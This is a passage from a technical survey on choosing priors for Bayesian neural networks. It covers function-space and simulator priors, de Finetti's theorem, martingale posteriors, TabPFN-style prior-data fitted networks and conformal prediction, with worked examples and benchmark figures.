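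$$\log p(D\mid w) + \log p(w) - \frac{1}{2}\log\det \mathcal J(w), \qquad \mathcal J(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big].$$

$J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and the average runs over inputs that the user chooses. Take a line with slope $e^w$, where $w$ is standard normal. Before any data are seen, the most probable weight is 0, which gives a slope of 1. The last term of the objective is $-w$ up to a constant, so the maximum moves to $w = -1$, and the most probable slope is 0.37. For regression with normal noise, $\mathcal J(w)$ is proportional to the Fisher information matrix when the average runs over the training inputs, so the correction divides the prior by the Jeffreys prior.

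On a test problem with the correct prior and noise level, this method found more probable functions than ordinary MAP estimation, overfitted less and had lower test error. Small changes to the weights it found also had less effect, because the last term favours small derivatives. But Qiu and colleagues report several failures.

- If two hidden units have identical weights, raising one outgoing weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the function unchanged. The determinant is then zero and the objective infinite, whatever the data. Permutation symmetry creates such points in almost every network.
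- When the model assumed ten times the true noise, the correction overwhelmed the data and the network underfitted. Ordinary MAP estimation was much less sensitive to this mistake.
- The inputs in the average have to resemble the test inputs.
- The most probable function is not always closer to the Bayesian average than the function given by the most probable weights.

Adding a small constant to the diagonal of $\mathcal J(w)$ fixes the first failure. The determinant still takes too much computation for a large network, so Qiu and colleagues approximate the correction with a penalty on how much the outputs change when they add small random noise to all the weights. This lowered the error on seven of eight regression datasets. For a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 96.4% compared with 96.3%, and average calibration error fell from 2.6% to 2.1%. They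 conclude that the distinction between functions and weights matters less without a well-motivated prior.

### Simulators and rules

Engineers often have a well-motivated prior in the form of a simulator. Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, illustrate this with a motor-driven pendulum, whose angle $\varphi$ follows approximately

$$\ddot\varphi = \frac{m g l \sin\varphi + C u}{I}.$$

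Here $m$, $l$ and $I$ are the pendulum's mass, length and moment of inertia, $g$ is gravity, $u$ is the motor input, and $C$ converts it to torque. An engineer may not know these constants exactly but can give each a plausible range. A draw from the function prior is then

$$h(x) = \text{simulator}(x;\, \text{random constants}) + \delta(x),$$

where $\delta$ is a draw from a Gaussian process that represents what the simulator leaves out, such as friction. A small variance for $\delta$ expresses trust in the simulator, and a long lengthscale means that its errors are smooth. To train, Treven and colleagues use these draws to estimate the gradient of the log prior density at a set of inputs. They then move the predictions of several networks at once, following both this gradient and the data, and adjust the weights to match. The simulator can be any program that returns an output for a given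 input.

They tested the method on simulations of a pendulum, gene expression in single cells, a greenhouse and a race car, and on a real radio-controlled car. In each case, the prior came from a crude simulator. With few data points, the method had the best or nearly the best test likelihood, and with many it matched the best alternatives. Of the four simulated systems, only the pendulum needed the Gaussian process term. For the other three, varying the simulator's constants was apparently enough to cover its errors.

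People also know rules that fall short of a simulator. For instance, mirroring a photograph of a cat should not change its class. Let $V(w)$ be the average squared difference between a network's class probabilities for unlabelled photographs and for their mirror images. A prior could then be

$$p(w) \propto p_0(w)\,e^{-\lambda V(w)},$$

where $p_0$ is a standard weight prior and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the rule. With $\lambda = 100$, a violation of 0.05 cuts the prior density by a factor of about 150. Sam and colleagues proposed in 2024 to express domain knowledge through losses of this kind and learn a weight prior that favours networks with a low loss. Such a prior states a belief that people really hold, but $p_0$ still determines the relative probabilities of all the networks that obey the rule.

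### Images and learned features

A kernel for photographs is much harder to justify than one for carbon dioxide. For CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues used an RBF kernel with a typical lengthscale of 512 and a typical variance of 8. If the pixel values have variance 1, the average squared distance between two unrelated photographs is 2 × 3,072 = 6,144, and the kernel gives them a correlation of

$$e^{-6144/512^2} \approx 0.98.$$

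The scores for one class would then have a standard deviation of 2.8, but would differ between two photographs by only about 0.6. A typical function from this target prior therefore favours the same few classes for every photograph, the same fault that Wenzel and colleagues found in the Gaussian weight prior. For MNIST, Tran and colleagues used a variance of 1, and each draw from the tuned prior then spread its class probabilities fairly evenly. The lower variance makes the draws less confident but no more dependent on the image.

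A shorter lengthscale would not solve the problem, because pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two pictures show the same thing. Fortuin describes kernels modelled on convolutional networks, which do better on images, and deep kernels, which apply an RBF kernel to features computed by a network. But Fortuin considers it nearly impossible to choose that network's weights before seeing data. In practice, people learn them from the data, which makes the prior empirical again.

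Rochussen and Fortuin raise a more general objection. Most function-space priors are Gaussian processes, and they argue that using one reduces Bayesian deep learning to approximate inference in a Gaussian process. This gives up the features that a network could learn, as the infinite-width limit does. In the sine-wave experiment, the network's predictions were very similar to those of the exact Gaussian process, which supports their argument. When the approximation is that good, the main remaining reason to use a network is that it can handle more data.

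Image experiments by Cinquin and colleagues suggest that a network can keep its advantage over a Gaussian process even when it is given a Gaussian process prior. On MNIST, their convolutional network with this prior reached 98.9% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for an approximate Gaussian process. This may be because the penalty acts on a limited number of context points, while tens of thousands of labels still shape the features. But the network with an isotropic Gaussian prior over its weights and a standard Laplace approximation also reached 98.9%, so the results give little evidence that the function prior itself improved accuracy.

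It helped more with recognising images from outside the training distribution, although how much depended heavily on the context points. A network trained on FashionMNIST distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images with 99.4% accuracy when the context points were handwritten Japanese characters, but only 79.7% when they were random noise, about the same as with the standard Laplace approximation.

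## Is a parameter prior needed if only predictions matter?

Predicting the label of a new image doesn't require a distribution over weights, only a rule that turns training data into class probabilities. Several methods specify such a rule directly. But using a rule that ignores the order of the examples is equivalent to using some prior, even if nobody has written that prior down.

### Predictions without weights

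The predictive distribution averages over the weights, so a user of the predictions never sees them. Very different priors can also give identical predictions. For example, we can restrict an isotropic Gaussian prior on a network with a layer of 64 units to the weight vectors in which the units are sorted by the size of their first incoming weight. These vectors hold only about 10⁻⁸⁹ of the original prior's probability, but every prediction stays the same, before and after training, because each excluded network has a reordered copy among those that remain.

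Some statisticians object to parameters in general. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, recall that Bruno de Finetti considered a parameter "metaphysical" and wanted probabilities only for observable things, and that Seymour Geisser called parameters "artificial constructs". Fong and colleagues argue that predictions are about observable things, so specifying them removes the need for beliefs about parameters that may mean nothing in the real world.

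The usual reply is that data alone don't determine what to predict for a new input. A rule that memorises the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and predicts "ship" for every other image fits the training data perfectly. Rejecting it requires a preference that doesn't come from those labels. In Bayesian inference the prior expresses this preference, and someone who specifies predictions directly needs such a preference too.

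### De Finetti's theorem and a coin

A coin makes the reply exact. Suppose someone refuses to put a distribution on the coin's bias (its long-run frequency of heads) and predicts with a simple rule. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

This gives 1/2 before any tosses and 8/12, or 0.67, after 7 heads in 10.

The rule also gives a probability to every sequence of tosses. For heads, heads, tails it is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and for tails, heads, heads it is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. In general, any particular sequence with $h$ heads in $n$ tosses has probability

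$$\frac{h!\,(n-h)!}{(n+1)!} = \int_0^1 p^h(1-p)^{n-h}\,dp.$$

The right-hand side is the marginal likelihood of the sequence under a uniform prior on the bias $p$. The person who refused to choose a prior therefore makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

De Finetti proved in the 1930s that if a prediction rule makes an unlimited sequence of tosses exchangeable, exactly one prior on the bias gives the same predictions. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering the outcomes doesn't change its probability. A different rule corresponds to a different prior. For instance, $(h+10)/(n+20)$ gives 0.57 after 7 heads in 10 tosses, and it corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on 1/2 with a standard deviation of 0.11.

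Predicting with the observed frequency $h/n$ can be equivalent to using a prior, even though it seems free of assumptions. If the rule gives heads probability 1/2 on the first toss and $h/n$ on every later toss, then after a head on the first toss it gives heads probability 1 on every later toss. The equivalent prior is Bernardo's reference prior for a single toss, which allows only a coin that always lands heads and a coin that always lands tails.

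One prediction isn't enough to identify the prior. The first rule gives 0.67 after 7 heads in 10 and also after 665 heads in 998. Ten more heads would raise the first prediction to 0.82 but leave the second at 0.67. The prior determines how predictions change as data arrive, so identifying it requires predictions for several tosses together. Similarly, the fault in Wenzel and colleagues' random classifiers appeared only in their predictions for two photographs together.

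For an image classifier, the observations are pairs of an image and its label. By extensions of de Finetti's theorem, a prediction rule that treats these pairs as exchangeable has an equivalent prior over the joint distributions of images and labels. These distributions need not come from a particular network, let alone one with independent normal weights. The sceptics are therefore right that a prior over *parameters* is optional, but an exchangeable rule still implies a prior over distributions.

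### When the order matters

Some prediction rules are not exchangeable. Suppose that after each toss the new probability of heads is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the toss was heads. Starting from 1/2, the probability is 0.55 after seven heads followed by three tails, but 0.70 if the three tails come first. No prior on a fixed bias can reproduce both. The rule would be reasonable for a coin that is slowly bending, but not for someone who believes all the tosses are alike. Conventional network training isn't exactly exchangeable either, because the result depends on the order of the batches.

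This rule still satisfies a weaker condition. Its probabilities of heads form a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the current one. If the current probability is $P$, the next will on average be $0.9P + 0.1P = P$. Without this property, a rule can give toss 12 a different probability of heads from toss 11 before we observe either. Fong and colleagues give up exchangeability but require the martingale property, which ensures that the predictions settle down in the long run and that simulating future data from the rule adds no bias.

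### Martingale posteriors

Fong and colleagues attribute uncertainty about a quantity to missing observations. For example, anyone who had seen infinitely many tosses of a coin would know its bias, so their method simulates the missing tosses.

1. Predict the next observation from the data.
2. Sample an outcome from that prediction.
3. Update the prediction as if the outcome were real.
4. Repeat until further outcomes hardly change the prediction.
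5. Compute the quantity of interest from the completed dataset.

Starting again from the real data gives a different completed dataset and a different value. The distribution of these values is the martingale posterior.

With the rule $(h+1)/(n+2)$ and 7 heads in 10, the first simulated toss is heads with probability 8/12. If it is heads, the next is heads with probability 9/13, and so on. The proportion of heads settles at a different value in each run, and these values have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13, exactly as in the posterior under a uniform prior. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that this match with the posterior holds quite generally when the predictions come from a prior and a likelihood. Fong and colleagues demonstrated it with ten measurements from a normal distribution, where adding 1,000 simulated measurements was enough to reproduce the exact posterior closely.

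The new approach uses prediction rules that were not derived from a prior. The simplest rule, which gives the Bayesian bootstrap, draws each new observation at random from those seen so far. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it gives a sensible estimate of the probability of heads, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.14. But after 10 heads in 10, it assigns probability 1 to the coin always landing heads, and on photographs it could only generate copies of the training images. Fong and colleagues therefore develop smoother rules. They accept that choosing a rule is subjective, but think it is no more subjective than choosing a likelihood.

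The rule for the bending coin is a martingale, but its steps never shrink, so every simulated coin ends up landing always heads or always tails, which is an absurd conclusion from 7 heads in 10. The rule $(h+1)/(n+2)$ also steps towards the latest outcome, but its step size, $1/(n+3)$, shrinks as $n$ grows. The choice of step sizes therefore determines the spread of the result, as a prior would.

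### The version for deep networks

Retraining a classifier after every simulated label would take far too long. Zhumekenov, Jasra and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the retraining with one gradient step. They start from a trained network, pick a training image $X$ at random, draw a label $Y$ from the network's own class probabilities, and update the weights by

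$$w_k = w_{k-1} + \frac{\tau}{N+k}\,P_k^{-1}\,\nabla \log p(Y \mid X, w_{k-1}).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images, $\tau$ scales the steps, and the matrix $P_k$ rescales them in different directions. The weights form a martingale because the average gradient over the possible labels is zero:

$$\sum_y p(y \mid X, w)\,\nabla\log p(y \mid X, w) = \nabla \sum_y p(y \mid X, w) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

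The weights therefore wander around the starting point in ever smaller steps. Each run yields one network, and the prediction averages over many runs.

They first tried a network with 20 weights on 500 points in a plane, where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo could provide a reference. The version they recommend treats each layer's weights and biases as separate blocks in $P_k$. Its accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 93.0% for the reference, but its calibration error was about twice as large. The recommended version also needed more computation in total, taking 163 seconds on six processor threads, while the reference took 405 seconds on one.

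On MNIST, with a convolutional network of 47,154 weights, the block version would have needed too much memory, which left versions with no rescaling or with a diagonal $P_k$. In the table, disagreement is the mutual information between the label and the choice of sampled network. It is zero when all the networks agree and can't exceed 2.3 with ten classes.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Disagreement |
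|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network alone | 98.77% | 0.001 | 0 |
| No rescaling | 98.77% | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Diagonal, computed once | 98.37% | 0.605 | 1.877 |
| Diagonal, running average | 97.97% | 0.327 | 0.908 |
| Diagonal, recomputed periodically | 98.63% | 0.058 | 0.174 |

Without rescaling, the method took over an hour to produce 100 networks that were practically copies of the first. With diagonal rescaling, it produced far too much uncertainty. Zhumekenov and colleagues suspect that a diagonal matrix leaves out correlations between weights that the method needs, and suggest layer-by-layer approximations like those that Immer and colleagues used. *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (2025) also tests a different algorithm on MNIST, one that processes each image once. It concludes that the task of predicting the digits alone did not require a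 model of uncertainty.

The starting network also reintroduces the prior that the method was supposed to avoid. In the small experiment, the starting network was the average of posterior samples under a standard normal prior, and for MNIST it was trained with weight decay. Zhumekenov and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with the Bayesian posterior is imperfect because their method has no explicit prior, and they describe the likelihood and step sizes as inducing an implicit one.

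The martingale method also differs from a Bayesian posterior in how it treats weights that the data don't constrain. In a fully connected network, for example, the weights attached to MNIST's black corner pixels would stay at their starting values in every run instead of keeping their prior spread. This should make the method less vulnerable to corrupted images, but its samples can't represent any uncertainty about those weights.

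### Prior-data fitted networks

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) learns to make Bayesian predictions from example datasets. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe the training procedure in *Position*.

1. Draw a random data-generating process, such as a coin with a random bias.
2. Generate a dataset from it and set one example aside.
3. Give the network the rest of the dataset and the input of the example set aside, and have it output probabilities for the missing label.
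4. Adjust the network's weights to raise the probability of the true label.

Training repeats this for a huge number of synthetic datasets and then fixes the weights. The network takes a real training set as part of its input and predicts labels for new examples in one pass, without further training.

If $q$ is the network's output, training minimises the average of $-\log q(y \mid x, D)$. To see where the minimum lies, fix the input $x$ and the visible data $D$. Among all the synthetic datasets that contain this $D$ and $x$, the missing label is $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, D)$, which is the predictive distribution when the data generator is the prior. The average loss is then

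$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x,D)\log q(y \mid x,D) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x,D)\log p(y \mid x,D) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network, and the divergence is zero only when $q = p$, so the best network outputs the predictive distribution. If the coins' biases are uniformly distributed, on average two thirds of the synthetic coins that gave 7 heads in 10 tosses will give heads on the next toss. Predicting 0.667 for these coins has an average loss of 0.6365, while predicting the observed frequency of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.6391. The network can learn to predict 0.667 without representing a posterior over the bias.

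A real network may still fall short of the minimum, sometimes on very simple problems. Müller and colleagues trained the original PFN architecture on coin tosses and then tested it on runs of only heads. It couldn't compute the right probability because it couldn't count identical examples. The architecture combines examples with weighted averages, and the average of ten identical heads is the same as one head. The second version of TabPFN, the best-known PFN, avoids this by adding random noise to the inputs so that no two examples are identical.

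### The data generator is a prior

PFN training needs only samples from the prior, so the prior can be any program that generates datasets. The program can choose a different network architecture for each dataset, which would be difficult with Monte Carlo sampling. But someone has to write the program, and any dataset it cannot generate has probability zero under the prior.

Müller and colleagues describe a generator that draws all the weights of a small network from a normal distribution, draws inputs at random, and uses the network's outputs as the targets. This is the isotropic Gaussian prior again, with the same problem of choosing its variance.

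TabPFN predicts one column of a table from the others. Its generator of synthetic tables builds random causal graphs, in which each node is a noisy function of other nodes, and takes each table's columns from randomly chosen nodes. An advantage over a prior on weights is that people can look at the synthetic tables and judge whether they resemble real ones. This is in effect the prior predictive check that Gelman and colleagues recommend.

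Developers also revise the generator in response to results on real data. Prior Labs, the company that makes TabPFN, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that benchmarks had exposed weaknesses on tables with many columns, on categories with many possible values, and on test rows from groups absent from the training rows. The company then adjusted the generator to produce more tables of these kinds. The prior is therefore partly empirical, even though the network never trains on a real table.

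### TabPFN's reach

TabPFN began with small tables, and its limits have grown quickly:

| Version | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

According to Müller and colleagues, the second version did better in 5 seconds than any rival method did with 4 hours of tuning. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, the best version of TabPFN-3.5 ranks first among 89 methods. It also ranks first overall on BeyondArena, which includes harder cases, such as predicting for a hospital or a later period absent from the training data. Tuned ensembles of conventional fully connected networks still do better there on grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets, but TabPFN-3.5 matches the best alternatives on grouped and time-ordered tables with at most 100,000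 rows.

Müller and colleagues, two of whom work at Prior Labs, predict that PFNs "will dominate most applications of Bayesian prediction". They argue that computing power is growing faster than the supply of real data in many fields, and that synthetic data can turn the extra computing power into better predictions. However, they expect large-scale problems such as language modelling to keep benefiting from a non-Bayesian treatment. Results on tabular data since then support their forecast for that field.

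### How close PFNs come to the exact answer

Good benchmark results don't show that a PFN outputs the predictive distribution of its own prior. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, tested directly whether it does. Earlier comparisons used simpler data and a Monte Carlo reference that predicted worse than the PFN it was meant to check.

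Hülskamp and colleagues took realistic table columns from the generator of TabICL, another PFN for tables. They generated the labels with networks that had two hidden layers of 16 units and Gaussian weights. This prior is simple enough for Monte Carlo sampling, so they could compute an accurate reference with 24 chains for each dataset. They then trained a PFN from scratch on the same prior. Its average loss was very close to the reference's at all dataset sizes, though slightly higher. The gap was largest at dataset sizes that were rare in training.

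No such reference exists for the complicated priors of commercial models, but one can check whether separately trained PFNs agree. They have the same target, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. On real datasets, two small TabICL-type PFNs chose different classes for 9.1% of test rows after training on about 10,000 synthetic datasets. Much more training reduced this only to 7.6%. Larger models helped a little, and averaging several PFNs in a deep ensemble improved predictions at every size tested. However, agreement would not prove that the networks are right, since they could share an error.

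Even a perfect PFN is optimal only for datasets like those its generator produces. Hülskamp and colleagues prove that if real datasets follow another distribution, the best predictor is the Bayesian one for that distribution. Training the network longer does not remove the error from a wrong prior.

### Uncertainty about other quantities

A PFN might give a blurry photograph a 50% probability of being a cat because such pictures are inherently ambiguous, or because the training set contained too few of them. Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, point out that the predictive distribution alone can't distinguish these causes. They simulate further labels for a fixed input, starting from the PFN's prediction and updating it with a formula that keeps it a martingale. They prove that if two PFNs start with different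 predictions, the results will very probably differ by at least the initial difference minus an amount that shrinks as the dataset grows. The procedure adds a measure of uncertainty but can't correct a bad initial prediction. They also use de Finetti's theorem to show that their method has an implicit prior, which depends on both the PFN and the updating formula.

*TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2026) uses TabPFN for every simulated step. It extends a table by several hundred rows, fits a linear or logistic regression to the extended table, and repeats this to get a distribution for the coefficients. Ng and colleagues checked in 30 settings how often a nominal 95% region contained the true coefficients. It contained them at least 90% of the time in every linear regression setting, but 78% of the time in the worst logistic regression setting.

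A Bayesian baseline did much worse in some settings, with only 9% on a wine dataset. But its prior was centred on the estimate from the same data, so it used the data twice, and the comparison is too favourable to TabPFN. The results are also surprising because TabPFN's predictions don't quite form a martingale. Müller and colleagues likewise found that a PFN's predictions become slightly more confident, on average, over the first few simulated steps. Ng and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is sufficient but not necessary, and advise users to check that the coefficients stabilise as the simulation gets longer.

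### Neural processes

Neural processes, which Garnelo and colleagues introduced in 2018, use similar architectures but learn from a collection of real datasets instead of a generator. The collection takes the place of the prior. This approach suits someone with thousands of related datasets, such as heart signals from many patients, and avoids the need to invent a generator. Rochussen and Fortuin's model is one example of a neural process.

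### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no prior, because it provides much less than a predictive distribution. It turns the output of any trained classifier into a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. To do this, one can set aside 999 labelled images not used in training and score each as one minus the probability the classifier gives its correct class. The 900th smallest score is the threshold, and the set for a new image contains every class whose score is at or below it. If the threshold is 0.85, a photograph with probabilities of 0.50 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.10 for all other classes together gets the set {cat, dog}.

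If the 999 images and the new one are exchangeable, the new image's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, apart from ties. The set therefore contains the correct class with a probability of at least 90%. This holds even if the classifier is useless, but one that gives random probabilities would produce sets of about nine of the ten classes. The choice of classifier still reflects preferences that data can't supply, and these determine how small the sets are.

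The guarantee is an average over images, so the sets could be right 99% of the time for clear photographs and 60% for blurry ones. The method also does not give a probability for each class within the set, or a way to tell ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. It can fail when new images differ systematically from the 999, for example because they are corrupted.

### Large image classifiers

Conformal prediction already works with image classifiers of any size, because it uses only their outputs. The other methods don't yet replace a prior over the weights of such a network. Martingale posteriors have given useful uncertainty estimates for networks with 20 weights but not with 47,154. The number of steps they take also grows with the size of the training set.

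CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 pixel values, would fit within TabPFN-3.5's limits on rows and columns. But its generator produces tables, not photographs, so its prior contains no information about what cats or trucks look like. When Prior Labs tested tables with an image column, it first passed each picture through DINOv3, a network trained on images, and reduced the output to 30 numbers. TabPFN then made a Bayesian prediction from those numbers. DINOv3's weights were fixed, so the prediction did not account for uncertainty about them.
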